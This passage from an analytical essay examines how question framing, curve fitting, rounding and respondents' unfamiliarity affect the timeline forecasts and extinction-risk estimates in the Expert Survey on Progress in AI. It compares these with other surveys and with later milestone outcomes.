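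But that calculation assumes that the low-thought group's answers reflect real opinions, which is in doubt. A more cautious approach ignores those answers and allows for any opinion the group might form. The group included 621 of the 2,704 respondents, so the share of all respondents who give extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance could be anywhere from 30% to 53%, compared with the published 38%. Treating everyone who chose less than "a lot" as having no view widens the range to between 17% and 76%.

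Medians can be fragile for the same reason. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of 5% or more. The median would drop below 5% if 8 in every 100 respondents lowered their answer from 5% or more to below 5%, and it would rise from 5% to 10% if 12 in every 100 raised theirs from below 10% to 10% or more. Far more than 12 in every 100 said they had thought little about the subject.

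The best way to narrow the range is to find out what people without views conclude when they have time to form them. A survey could give balanced material to a random sample of those who fail the filter and ask them again later. If 200 took part and 40% of them then gave at least a 10% chance, the estimate for all researchers in the example would be 0.70 × 47% + 0.30 × 40%, or about 45%. Sampling error in the follow-up would add only about two points of uncertainty in each direction, compared with the original 15, provided that those who took part were typical of the rest.

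## How question form moves timeline forecasts

A researcher with a rough idea of when machines will overtake people still has to turn it into numbers, and the surveyors decide which numbers to ask for. ESPAI randomly assigned respondents to different versions of its timeline questions, so comparing their answers shows how much that decision matters.

### Two large gaps

In 2023, respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years collectively forecast a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years. Those who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities collectively reached 50% only at 34 years. Grace and colleagues also found later forecasts with the fixed-years framing in 2016 and 2022.

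The choice of milestone made an even bigger difference. With both framings combined, respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 and of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2116, although the two definitions are nearly the same.

Both gaps already appear in the raw answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the median response to each question:

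| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

In one HLMI group, the median respondent expected a 50% chance after 20 years. In the other, the median chance after 20 years was 30%, and it took 40 years to reach 50%. (The last period differs between the milestones because of a mistake in an earlier round, which the surveyors kept for consistency.)

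The framing also affected forecasts about an everyday job. About 85% of the fixed-probabilities group thought machines would have an even chance of doing a retail salesperson's work by 2043. In the fixed-years group, the median probability for 2043 was only 50%. AI researchers know roughly what a salesperson does, but probably few have tried to predict when the job will be automated.

### Why the framing might change the answer

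Norbert Schwarz and colleagues showed in 1985 that people treat the answer choices in a survey as information. They asked German adults how much television they watched each day. When the choices ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", 16% reported watching more than two and a half hours. When the choices started at "up to two and a half hours" and went up from there, 38% did. People who had never counted their viewing hours apparently assumed that the middle of the scale was typical and placed themselves near it.

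The years in ESPAI's questions could influence answers in the same way. A respondent asked for probabilities at 10, 20 and 50 years from now may infer that these dates cover the reasonable range and put the probability for the middle one near 50%. The salesperson answers fit this well, since the median probability for 20 years was exactly 50%.

Anchoring on the offered years can be only part of the explanation, because it fits the answers about FAOL badly. The fixed-probabilities group put the 50% point 70 years away, later than any date the fixed-years group saw. If respondents shift their forecasts toward the dates they are offered, the fixed-years group should have given earlier forecasts for FAOL. Instead, its median probability after 50 years was 10%, which the fixed-probabilities group reached after 40 years.

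The offered probabilities may matter more. Asking for the year in which a milestone reaches a 90% chance presupposes that such a year exists. Respondents could type "never", but they had to think of it themselves, whereas the fixed-years group could express the same doubt by entering a low probability. The fixed-probabilities framing may thus lead people to imagine the milestone arriving and then estimate when.

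Dreksler and colleagues ran a similar comparison in their survey about AI systems with subjective experience. They asked some people for the probability that such a system already existed, would exist by 2034 and would exist by 2100. They asked others for the years in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. After fitting a curve to each person's answers, they found that the year in which the chance reached 50% did not differ significantly between the two framings (p = 0.882).

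This is evidence that unfamiliarity does not fully explain the gap in ESPAI. Most AI researchers have probably thought no more about machine consciousness than about HLMI, so if unfamiliarity were the full explanation, the framing should have affected answers about consciousness at least as much.

But the lack of a gap may depend on the shape of the fitted curves. Among AI researchers, the median probability was 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100, and nobody had to answer about the years between. A straight line between those two answers would reach 50% around 2070, twenty years later than the other group's median of 2050. A curve that climbs quickly and then flattens would reach 50% much sooner.

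The same survey indicates roughly how many people have no true answer to give under the fixed-probabilities framing. When Dreksler and colleagues asked researchers directly how likely it was that AI would *never* have subjective experience, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 29%. For someone who puts "never" above 10%, there is no year by which the chance reaches 90%, yet respondents given this framing had to enter one. They warn that this may have made the forecasts in that framing too early.

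### Tasks and occupations

According to *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Katja Grace originally meant "task" so broadly that a whole occupation would count as one complicated task. On that reading, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) cannot arrive before full automation of labor (FAOL). But respondents forecast that HLMI would arrive 69 years before FAOL.

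The inconsistency goes beyond those two questions. Grace and colleagues' chart of forecast dates places the automation of surgeons and of AI researchers later than HLMI. In aggregate, respondents expected machines to do every task better than people before machines could do either job.

Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. But the questions were assigned at random, so the two groups should have held much the same views.

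The questions before FAOL may explain part of the gap. Respondents first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and estimate when that would happen, before forecasting the automation of all occupations. The HLMI group did not go through these steps.

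*Support theory*, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, predicts that such a list will change people's estimates. In their theory, people judge a possibility by how much evidence for it comes to mind, compared with the evidence for the alternative:

*judged probability = support for the event / (support for the event + support for the alternative)*

People usually judge an event more likely when the ways it could happen are spelled out, because they overlook many of them when they consider a general description. Tversky and Koehler found, for example, that people gave a higher total probability to death from heart disease, cancer or another natural cause than to death from "natural causes".

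The alternative to full automation is that at least one occupation is not automated. Suppose a respondent has 6 units of support for full automation by some date and 4 for the general idea that some occupation won't be automated by then. The judged probability of full automation is its share of the total support, 6/10 or 60%. If the respondent has just pictured surgeons (3 units), scientists (3) and everyone else (4) as possible exceptions, support for the alternative rises to 10, and the judged probability of full automation falls to 6/16, or 38%, even though the respondent has learned nothing new about AI.

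Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, and mention several explanations that involve no error by respondents. One is that only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, so people answering the FAOL question may have allowed for wars or economic collapse.

That cannot explain much of the difference. The median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. If respondents thought the milestones were equivalent and would have given FAOL 30% without disruption, then even if disruption ruled it out completely:

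*2% = 30% × (chance of no disruption), so chance of no disruption = 7%*

The typical respondent would have had to see a 93% chance of a major disruption to science within 20 years. Few AI researchers can be that pessimistic about science as a whole.

Respondents may also have understood "tasks" and "occupations" differently. In their preprint, Grace and colleagues suggest that people may have thought of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks. The answers about which occupation would be automated last give this limited support, since respondents evidently thought of jobs like their own at least as readily as manual ones. The largest category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56.

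Another possibility is that people took FAOL to mean that employers had replaced their workers, even though the question includes the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) makes this mistake when it describes the FAOL estimate as requiring economic deployment. Language models wrote most of the report's first draft, but researchers checked it and the error remained. A respondent hurrying through a survey could easily misread the question the same way.

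These explanations still matter for how people use the forecasts. If respondents misread FAOL as being about adoption, 2116 is their answer to a different question, though it might be a thoughtful one. If thinking of surgeons and scientists changed their minds, the HLMI group might also have given later dates after doing the same.

### From three answers to one curve

The published dates combine thousands of answers in different formats, so they also depend on how the surveyors process those answers. Grace and colleagues fitted a *gamma distribution* to each person's three answers. This is a smooth curve, often used for waiting times, with one number that sets its shape and another that stretches it along the time axis.

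Suppose someone in the fixed-probabilities group gives the median answers for HLMI, which are 10% after 5 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 50. If *F(t)* is the curve's probability of arrival within *t* years, the surveyors look for the curve with the smallest total error:

*error = (F(5) − 0.10)² + (F(20) − 0.50)² + (F(50) − 0.90)²*

A gamma curve with a shape of 1.6 and a scale of 15.6 years gives 9%, 50% and 89%, which is very close. In the fixed-years group, a respondent who gave the median answers would say 10% after 10 years, 30% after 20 and 50% after 40. The best-fitting gamma curve for those answers gives roughly 13%, 27% and 51%. It misses all three slightly because a curve with two adjustable numbers usually cannot pass through three points.

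The surveyors then average everyone's curves year by year. After 20 years, these two respondents' curves are at 50% and 27%, so their average is about 39%. The average reaches 50% after about 27 years, a date neither respondent gave.

The researchers average probabilities rather than years because a few answers of "never" would dominate an average of years. They recorded "never" as 100 million years, and Adamczewski reports that the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was 784,000 years. Three people answering "never" in a group of about 390 could produce that figure.

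Adamczewski tested how much the results depend on each of these choices. The gamma curve fits some respondents' answers badly. One respondent expected a 90% chance after 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. But replacing the gamma curves with more flexible ones that match all three answers hardly changed the combined forecast.

The method of combining the curves matters much more. An average gives weight to people with extreme views. If a fifth of respondents think a milestone is all but impossible, the average probability cannot rise much above 80%, however sure everyone else is. The median ignores how extreme those people are, so it starts lower than the average and later overtakes it.

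Adamczewski prefers the median, though with very little confidence that it is better, and also pools the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight. The result looks quite different from the published ones:

| Method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, average of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

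(Adamczewski's code puts the 50% point for FAOL at 2110, slightly earlier than the 2116 in the published paper.)

The argument for pooling is that readers will remember only one number anyway, usually the HLMI forecast. Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cite the survey and found seven that reported either milestone. Six gave only the HLMI forecast, one gave both, and none gave only FAOL. Anyone who learned about the survey from one of those seven works most likely saw only the earlier date and didn't learn that a similar question produced a much later one.

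However, pooling can make the forecast look more settled than it is. The combined curve goes from 20% to 80% in 55 years, compared with 79 years for HLMI alone, even though it includes a second question with very different answers. The combined forecast of 2073 is a compromise between two groups who answered different questions. Adamczewski also recommends showing the range of individual views to better convey the uncertainty. For automation by 2048, the middle half of respondents gave chances from 1% to 60%. Adamczewski acknowledges that part of this range comes from the framing, so a purist might call expert opinion undefined or unstable rather than divided.

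Changes in forecasts over time are more reliable than any single date, provided the question form stays the same. Among respondents given fixed probabilities, the 50% date for HLMI moved about 12 years closer between 2022 and 2023 (95% confidence interval roughly 8 to 17 years). Framing cannot explain that shift, because it was the same in both years.

### Whether unfamiliarity causes the gaps

Replying to critics, Grace lists inconsistency between framings among the survey's most serious limitations. If respondents answer inconsistently because they have no settled forecast, the gaps between framings should be smaller among those who have thought more about the subject. Neither Grace and colleagues nor Adamczewski reports the gaps separately for this group.

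The trend over time gives a rough indication. AI researchers have presumably heard far more about human-level AI since 2016, so a gap that comes from unfamiliarity should have narrowed:

| Survey | Years until 50% chance of HLMI | Years until 50% chance of FAOL | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 45 | 120 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 38 | 142 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 24 | 93 | 3.9 |

The gap was smallest in absolute terms in 2023, but it grew relative to the length of the forecasts. The 2016 FAOL figure comes from only about 97 people, so the growth may not be real. Still, there is no sign that more exposure to the subject made the answers more consistent.

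A direct test is possible with the public data. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* introduces Adamczewski's open-source code, which lets anyone run their own analysis. The survey asked respondents how much they had thought about when HLMI will arrive, which is the most relevant measure of familiarity for this test.

The simplest version would not need any fitted curves. An analyst could count the people whose answers imply at least a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years. In the fixed-probabilities group, these are the people who put the 50% point at 20 years or less. In the fixed-years group, they are the people who gave 50% or more for 20 years. The framing effect is the difference between the two shares:

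*framing effect = share in fixed-probabilities group − share in fixed-years group*

The analyst would then calculate the effect separately for people who had thought a lot about the subject and people who had thought little about it. If unfamiliarity causes the effect, it should be clearly larger in the second group.

If familiarity with HLMI timing is distributed like familiarity with AI's social impacts, each framing had about 200 low-thought and 350 high-thought respondents. With groups of that size, researchers could reliably detect a difference of about 18 percentage points between the framing effects in the two groups. The comparison could therefore show whether the effect almost disappears among people who have thought more, but it might miss a modest reduction.

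The same comparison would be harder to interpret for HLMI and FAOL. People who have thought carefully about automation may have good reasons to distinguish doing every task from doing every job, so if their forecasts for the two still differed, that would not necessarily be an error. A gap between the two framings of the HLMI question is harder to justify, because both concern the same event on the same timescale.

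### How the forecasts have held up

Events offer another way to judge the framings. The table shows six of the 2023 milestones with their main conditions and the combined forecasts from both framings:

| Milestone | Main conditions | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Build a payment website | From specifications, with secure payments, without more human input | By 2028 |
| Fine-tune a language model | From a one-sentence description, improving an open model on a chosen benchmark | By 2028 |
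| Replicate a machine learning paper | To the standards of the ML Reproducibility Challenge, without more human input | 2035 |
| Write a machine learning paper | From a one-sentence question, good enough for a leading conference | 2042 |
| Prove publishable theorems | Routinely and autonomously, for top journals, including choosing the theorems | 2045 |
| Solve a long-unsolved mathematics problem | One from a list, such as the Millennium Prize problems, without more human input | 2050 |

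A milestone counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could achieve it within a year if the lab chose to. A milestone can therefore be feasible before anyone demonstrates it.

The last milestone in the table, which respondents expected latest, has the clearest evidence of being met. The Decoder reported that in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, and that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The conjecture's age makes this a strong case that AI met the milestone about 24 years ahead of the forecast. The milestone's wording also rules out further human input, so the case depends partly on how much guidance the model received.

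The theorem milestone is less clear-cut despite its earlier forecast. Disproving a famous conjecture shows that AI can produce publishable proofs, but the milestone also requires AI to choose worthwhile theorems by itself and to do so routinely.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude ported about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. That is a much larger job than building a payment website, but an engineer supervised it, and the website milestone allows no further human input. For fine-tuning, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen et al., 2026) reports that AI agents could reduce ten measurable failures in small open models. Both coding milestones were therefore very probably feasible by late 2026, slightly ahead of the forecasts.

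In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. This suggests that AI did not yet reliably meet the paper-writing milestone. It does not show whether AI met the replication milestone, since replicating a published study requires no new research idea.

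For the mathematics problem, the fixed-probabilities framing probably came closer to the actual date, because it tends to produce earlier forecasts. If its forecast was half as distant as the fixed-years one, as with HLMI, the two might have been around 18 and 36 years, but the event took less than three. Both groups underestimated progress in mathematics by much more than the framing changed their answers.

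This is also weak evidence that the framing is better in general. Only three years have passed, so a forecast of 2035 can already be proved too late but not yet too early. A check in 2023 might have favored the other framing. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks from the 2016 survey, and respondents in later rounds gave later dates than the 2016 respondents for 15 of them, which suggests that many of the original forecasts were too early.

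The earliest date the fixed-years group considered was 10 years away, so any probability they appear to give for 2026 comes from the shape of the fitted gamma curve. Analysts will first be able to score the group's own answers in October 2033, by comparing how many milestones AI has met with the probabilities respondents gave.

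## What a 5% answer to an extinction question means

The median answer to ESPAI's extinction questions was usually 5%. Many respondents could have thought "unlikely, but not impossible" and written down a familiar small number, so the median may not mean that the typical AI researcher sees a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe.

### Four questions about the worst outcomes

All three versions of the 2023 extinction question ask for the probability of something "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the first version, the cause is "future AI advances". In the second, it is "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third adds a 100-year limit to the first.

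Nearly all respondents had also answered the broader question about the long-run impact of HLMI, shown in the last row.

| Question | People | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19% | 51% |
| AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14% | 41% |
| Extremely bad impact of HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

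For the extinction questions, Grace and colleagues report the share of people who answered *more than* 10% in one passage and 10% or more elsewhere. The second description must be right, because if 51% had answered more than 10% to the question about loss of control, the median would be above 10%, which it isn't.

The answers to the first and second versions differed much less than their medians did (5% and 10%). If about seven of the 661 people who saw the second version had answered 5% instead of 10%, all four medians would have been 5%.

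### When a part seems likelier than the whole

AI advances could cause human extinction through loss of control of advanced AI, or in other ways, such as terrorists using AI to design a virus. Extinction through loss of control therefore can't be more probable than extinction through AI in general, yet respondents' median and mean estimates were both higher for loss of control.

As with the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, different people answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves. But if everyone would have given the loss-of-control version a probability no higher than the other version's, the loss-of-control group's result should also be no higher, apart from chance.

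Chance could explain the gap between 47% and 51%, since random assignment alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the three-point gap between the means, because it would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred if individual answers vary by about 25 percentage points. The medians were also 5% and 10% in 2022, although only 149 and 162 people answered the two versions that year.

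Some respondents would therefore probably have given the part a higher number than the whole, but the data do not show who they are or how many. Tversky and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called this error the *conjunction fallacy*. In 1982, they asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that this would happen *and* that the Soviet Union would invade Poland. The second group gave a probability about three times as high, presumably because the invasion supplied a reason for the break. Mentioning loss of control may similarly help respondents picture how AI could lead to extinction.

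Respondents may also have read the second version as a question about how likely extinction is *if* humans cannot control AI. Someone with coherent beliefs could then give a higher answer just by misunderstanding the question. For example, a respondent who sees a 20% chance of losing control, and a 50% chance of extinction in that case, would answer 50% on this reading and 10% on the intended one.

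Answers to the three extinction questions averaged about 17%, but on the broader impact question, largely the same respondents gave extremely bad outcomes an average of only 9%. At least some of them must have considered extinction or disempowerment more likely than an "extremely bad" outcome.

They could have had good reasons. Some may think losing power to machines would be bad but not extremely bad. Others may worry about AI weaker than HLMI, which the impact question does not cover.

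The format probably contributed too. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found in 2005 that when people assign probabilities to a list of outcomes, their answers lean toward an equal split. An equal split is 20% for each of the impact question's five outcomes, but 50% for an event that either happens or doesn't. People with little idea of the answer would therefore tend to give higher numbers on the extinction questions.

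### Round numbers and "fifty-fifty"

*Heaping* is the piling up of answers on round numbers. On the impact question, about 20% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability from 5% to just under 10%. Most of them probably wrote exactly 5%, since very few people distinguish a 6% chance of catastrophe from a 7% chance.

In 2010, the economists Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari proposed a way to interpret such answers. They studied a large survey of older Americans that asks for many probabilities, such as the chance of living to 75. The pattern of a person's answers suggests how coarsely that person rounds, and each answer can then stand for a range:

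| How the person answers other questions | What "5%" could mean | What "10%" could mean | What "50%" could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses numbers such as 13 or 62 | 4.5% to 5.5% | 9.5% to 10.5% | 49.5% to 50.5% |
| Uses only multiples of 5 | 2.5% to 7.5% | 7.5% to 12.5% | 47.5% to 52.5% |
| Uses only multiples of 10 | (never says this) | 5% to 15% | 45% to 55% |
| Uses only 0, 50 and 100 | (never says this) | (never says this) | 25% to 75% |

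Analysts could apply this method to ESPAI, because the fixed-years group gave many other probabilities. It would probably show that the difference between answers of 5% and 10% often means little, since people who believe 7% could write either. But rounding can't explain a 5% answer from someone who believes the chance is one in a million, because rounding that to the nearest 5% gives 0%.

An answer of 50% is harder to interpret because some people who give it aren't estimating a probability. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in 1999 that people often answer 50% to mean they have no idea, as they might say "fifty-fifty" in conversation. Someone who answers 50% to a question about extinction may be doing the same.

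Kestin and Soares may have encouraged such answers at the Harvard event. The middle of their seven answer ranges was 40% to 60%, which they labeled "roughly a coin flip". The median answer before the talk was in that range, and on average people rated their confidence slightly below the middle of a five-point scale. Some may have thought catastrophe was about as likely as not, while others may have chosen the middle range to express that they didn't know.

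Answers of this kind affect means more than medians. Suppose a share *s* of respondents write 50% to say they have no idea, and the surveyors leave them out:

*mean without them = (published mean − 50% × s) / (1 − s)*

If *s* is 10%, the results for the two extinction questions without a deadline change as follows:

| | Published mean | Mean without them | Published median | Median without them |
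|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances | 16% | 12% | 5% | 5% |
| Inability to control AI | 19% | 16% | 10% | 5% |

The second median falls because only 51% of the answers were 10% or more. Removing about 14 of the 661 people would be enough to lower it to 5%.

ESPAI's public data can show how many people answered exactly 50%, but not what they meant by it. A short follow-up question to those people would have helped clarify their meaning.

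### The "1 in X" experiment

Karger and colleagues, who ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, also surveyed 912 college graduates. When first asked for probabilities as percentages, the graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI, close to the answers of the tournament's experts and superforecasters.

In a follow-up survey, Karger and colleagues showed people from the same sample ten examples of events with known probabilities. A coin lands on tails 1 time in 2, lightning kills about 1 person in 300,000, and a newborn American has about a 1 in 10 million chance of becoming president. Participants then filled in the X in a "1 in X" chance of extinction:

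| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The medians in the second set of answers were almost a million times smaller than the original ones. Yet people's view of the two risks relative to each other hardly changed. The median for AI was two-fifths of the median for all causes when people answered in percentages, and half of it in the new format.

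We also can't tell from the medians how many people changed their answer drastically, because a median can fall sharply even when many individual estimates don't. Imagine that 51 of 100 people first say 2% or more and the other 49 say 0% or 1%. If those 49 and two others later say 1 in 30 million, the median falls to 1 in 30 million even though 49 people still say 2% or more. This case is unlikely, since it requires everyone who started at 0% or 1% to settle on such a tiny number.

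Karger and colleagues changed both the format of the answer and the examples that people had just read at once. In Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger describes a further test that left out the least likely examples. Several participants gave AI extinction the lowest probability on the new list. They may have been copying a number without much thought, or saying as clearly as they could that the risk is very low. Karger was unsure how to interpret their answers.

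This suggests that the examples caused at least part of the effect, much as the answer choices affected reported television viewing in Schwarz's experiment. The format may matter too. Readers debated this in the comments on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a post by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament. One argued that people mostly see odds used for rare events, such as winning the lottery, and percentages used for elections and other events that could easily happen. Another suspected that the examples mattered more, and suggested giving one group the same rare examples as percentages and another group odds for common events, such as rolling a five with a die.

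The odds format can also mislead. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), chances below 1% can be clearer as a number of cases than as a percentage, because people don't have to deal with decimals. But readers who compare "1 in 500" with "1 in 700" may think the larger number means the larger risk. A survey respondent could make the same mistake and enter a larger X in "1 in X" to express more concern.

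When Karger was interviewed, nobody had tried the experiment on superforecasters or domain experts. A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected the effect to be smaller among them. Most of the tournament's experts already had views on extinction, and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Grace and colleagues similarly suggest that AI researchers' expertise and quantitative training may make them less susceptible to the effect. These arguments are reasonable, but the effect was so large that even a much smaller one would matter. If changing the format lowered researchers' answers by a factor of only ten, 5% would become 0.5%.

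Unlike the tournament's experts, many ESPAI respondents had given the subject little thought beforehand, so they lack one of these protections. They do have the mathematical training, which probably puts them between the college graduates and the experts.

Researchers can test which question formats work best by asking about rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from bee stings. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that a project led by Pavel Atanasov was doing this. Early results from a few hundred people showed that some formats produced more accurate answers than others, though Karger did not yet know whether this would hold up. A format that helps people estimate bee sting deaths might also help them estimate the risk of extinction, although human extinction has never happened, so they have no past cases to count.

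### The argument that 5% is a default number

Skeptics can use these findings to argue that 5% does not express a belief in a one-in-twenty chance. Their argument has four premises:

1. Many respondents had no probability in mind when they reached the question.
2. They had only a rough feeling, such as "unlikely but possible", and had to turn it into a percentage.
3. Few familiar numbers fit that feeling. An answer of 0% sounds dismissive and 20% sounds alarmed, so 5% is a natural choice.
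4. If 5% stands for "unlikely but possible", it should be a common answer whatever people know about the subject. ESPAI's median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and people who had barely thought about the subject also gave a median of 5% on the extinction questions.

They conclude that the published 5% shows how respondents translate "unlikely" into a number, and is little evidence of how large respondents think the risk is.

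The first two premises are plausible for a large share of respondents. Karger gives an example of the second in the interview. A journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Khan said she was optimistic and then put the chance at about 15%. Someone else could give the same number as a warning.

The third premise is less secure. An answer of 1% is just as familiar as 5% and also allows for the possibility. Grace and colleagues mention that a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers by Zhang and colleagues found a median of 2% for the same "extremely bad" outcome. So researchers do not automatically arrive at 5%, even when the question is nearly the same.

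The fourth premise is true, but it is weak evidence for the conclusion. If many people round their answers to 5%, the median can stay there even when opinions change a lot. Respondents who had barely thought about the subject might also have picked up a rough estimate from colleagues or the news, and they might still believe it.

The argument also applies to fewer answers than the median suggests. On the impact question, only about a fifth of respondents answered 5% or slightly more:

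| Answer for extremely bad outcomes | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | 42% |
| 5% to just under 10% | 20% |
| 10% or more | 38% |

If everyone in the middle row meant something far below 1%, the median would drop below 5%, but 38% of respondents would still have given extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance.

The public data allow a more direct test. If people write 5% when they have no view, that answer should be clearly more common among respondents who had thought little about the subject than among those who had thought a lot. Comparing the two groups' medians is not enough, because a group's median can be 5% even if few of its members gave that exact answer.

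### Grace's replies

Grace considers the possibility that people who write 5% mean a much smaller chance, such as 0.0001%, and gives several reasons to doubt it.

Someone who believes 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. This fits what Manski and Molinari found about rounding, and the 42% who answered below 5% on the impact question evidently felt free to use small numbers. Grace accepts that many answers of 0% and 1% may stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but points out that this hardly affects the results. If a fifth of respondents wrote 1% and meant practically zero, the mean would be 0.2 percentage points too high.

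The reply counts against the idea that people start with a tiny number and inflate it, but the default-number argument is about people who start with no number. Someone who merely feels that extinction is "unlikely" has no number to round and could choose 5% as easily as 1%. Many of the college graduates seem to have been in this position. If everyone who later gave odds of one in millions had first entered 0% or 1%, the original medians would probably have been lower than 2% and 5%.

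Grace also argues that many respondents gave much higher answers, which are hard to explain in the same way. If 5% means less than 1%, it is unclear whether 10% means less than 2%, or what 50% would mean. Grace thinks it would be strange if many people sincerely believed 10% or more but almost nobody believed 5%.

This is a strong objection to shrinking every answer by the same factor. It is weaker if people use numbers differently, with some writing 5% for "unlikely", some writing 50% for "no idea" and others reporting a careful estimate. A gap in the middle of the distribution also isn't so strange, because people who have studied the subject can hold estimates far above or far below 5%. Karger and colleagues later brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group put the risk by 2100 at 25%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.1%. The field as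 a whole is surely less divided, since these people were selected for their disagreement.

Grace also replies that if seeing examples of rare events permanently lowered people's estimates, she would expect respondents who had thought more about AI risk to give lower numbers, because they would have come across such examples. Those respondents actually gave somewhat higher numbers.

Self-selection aside, that is good evidence that thinking about AI does not usually lead researchers to conclude that the risk is tiny. But reading about AI doesn't give them practice with small probabilities. Superforecasters have the most relevant practice, and their estimates in the tournament were far lower than those of the AI experts. Their estimates aren't necessarily better, since they may know less about AI or be too skeptical of events without precedent, but experience with forecasting can evidently affect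 estimates differently than experience with AI does.

Finally, Grace doubts that the odds experiment produced better answers than ordinary questions do. In 2025, Grace knew of only one study that had found the effect, and called the result extreme and surprising. This doubt is well founded, because a 1 in 30 million chance of extinction from AI is a hundred times smaller than the chance that lightning kills a particular person. Few people who have studied AI would defend that number, and the participants who copied the lowest example weren't defending it either. The experiment gives good reason to distrust percentages from people without a settled view, but it doesn't establish that they really believe the chance is one in millions.

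Together, the replies make it unlikely that most ESPAI respondents privately consider the risk negligible. They are much weaker evidence that respondents who wrote 5% would reject 1% or 10% as a description of their view.

### Extinction, disempowerment and deadlines

The extinction questions also cover "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so even a respondent who chose 5% carefully may not have been estimating the chance that everyone dies. Respondents could interpret that phrase in very different ways. Grace explains that the surveyors wanted to include any outcome that would effectively end humanity, even if some people survived.

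A single percentage cannot show how respondents divided it between the two:

| Respondent | Extinction | Disempowerment without extinction | Answer to the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried mainly about extinction | 4% | 1% | 5% |
| Worried mainly about losing power | 0.1% | 4.9% | 5% |

Grace lists this ambiguity among the survey's main limitations and thinks the share for literal extinction may be low. Some respondents mentioned other risks in their comments, and AI researchers often seem more concerned about those. Grace also warns that "extinction" may bring different causes to mind than "disempowerment" does, so shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead.

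This ambiguity weakens one motive for the default-number argument. People who find a 5% chance of human extinction absurdly high may suspect that respondents could not have meant it. But a 5% chance that machines will eventually hold most of the power is much easier to believe, particularly for someone who expects machines to outperform humans at everything.

Two of the versions set no deadline, which leaves similar room for interpretation. In the project with 22 participants, Karger and colleagues also asked about the next 1,000 years and a wider set of disasters. These included AI causing the human population to fall by at least half, along with a large drop in wellbeing. The skeptics, who had put the risk by 2100 at 0.1%, gave this set a 30% chance, not far below the concerned group's 40%. A researcher could therefore give a high answer to a question about extinction or disempowerment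 with no deadline and still consider extinction this century very unlikely.

ESPAI's results suggest that the time limit made only a modest difference to the answers. With a limit of 100 years, 41% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 47% without a limit. Respondents may have expected most of the danger to come within a century, which would be consistent with their forecasts for HLMI, or they may have paid little attention to the limit. The results don't show how much of their 5% was for extinction, because no version of the question asked about extinction alone.

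## Naming the risk in the question, and who chooses to answer

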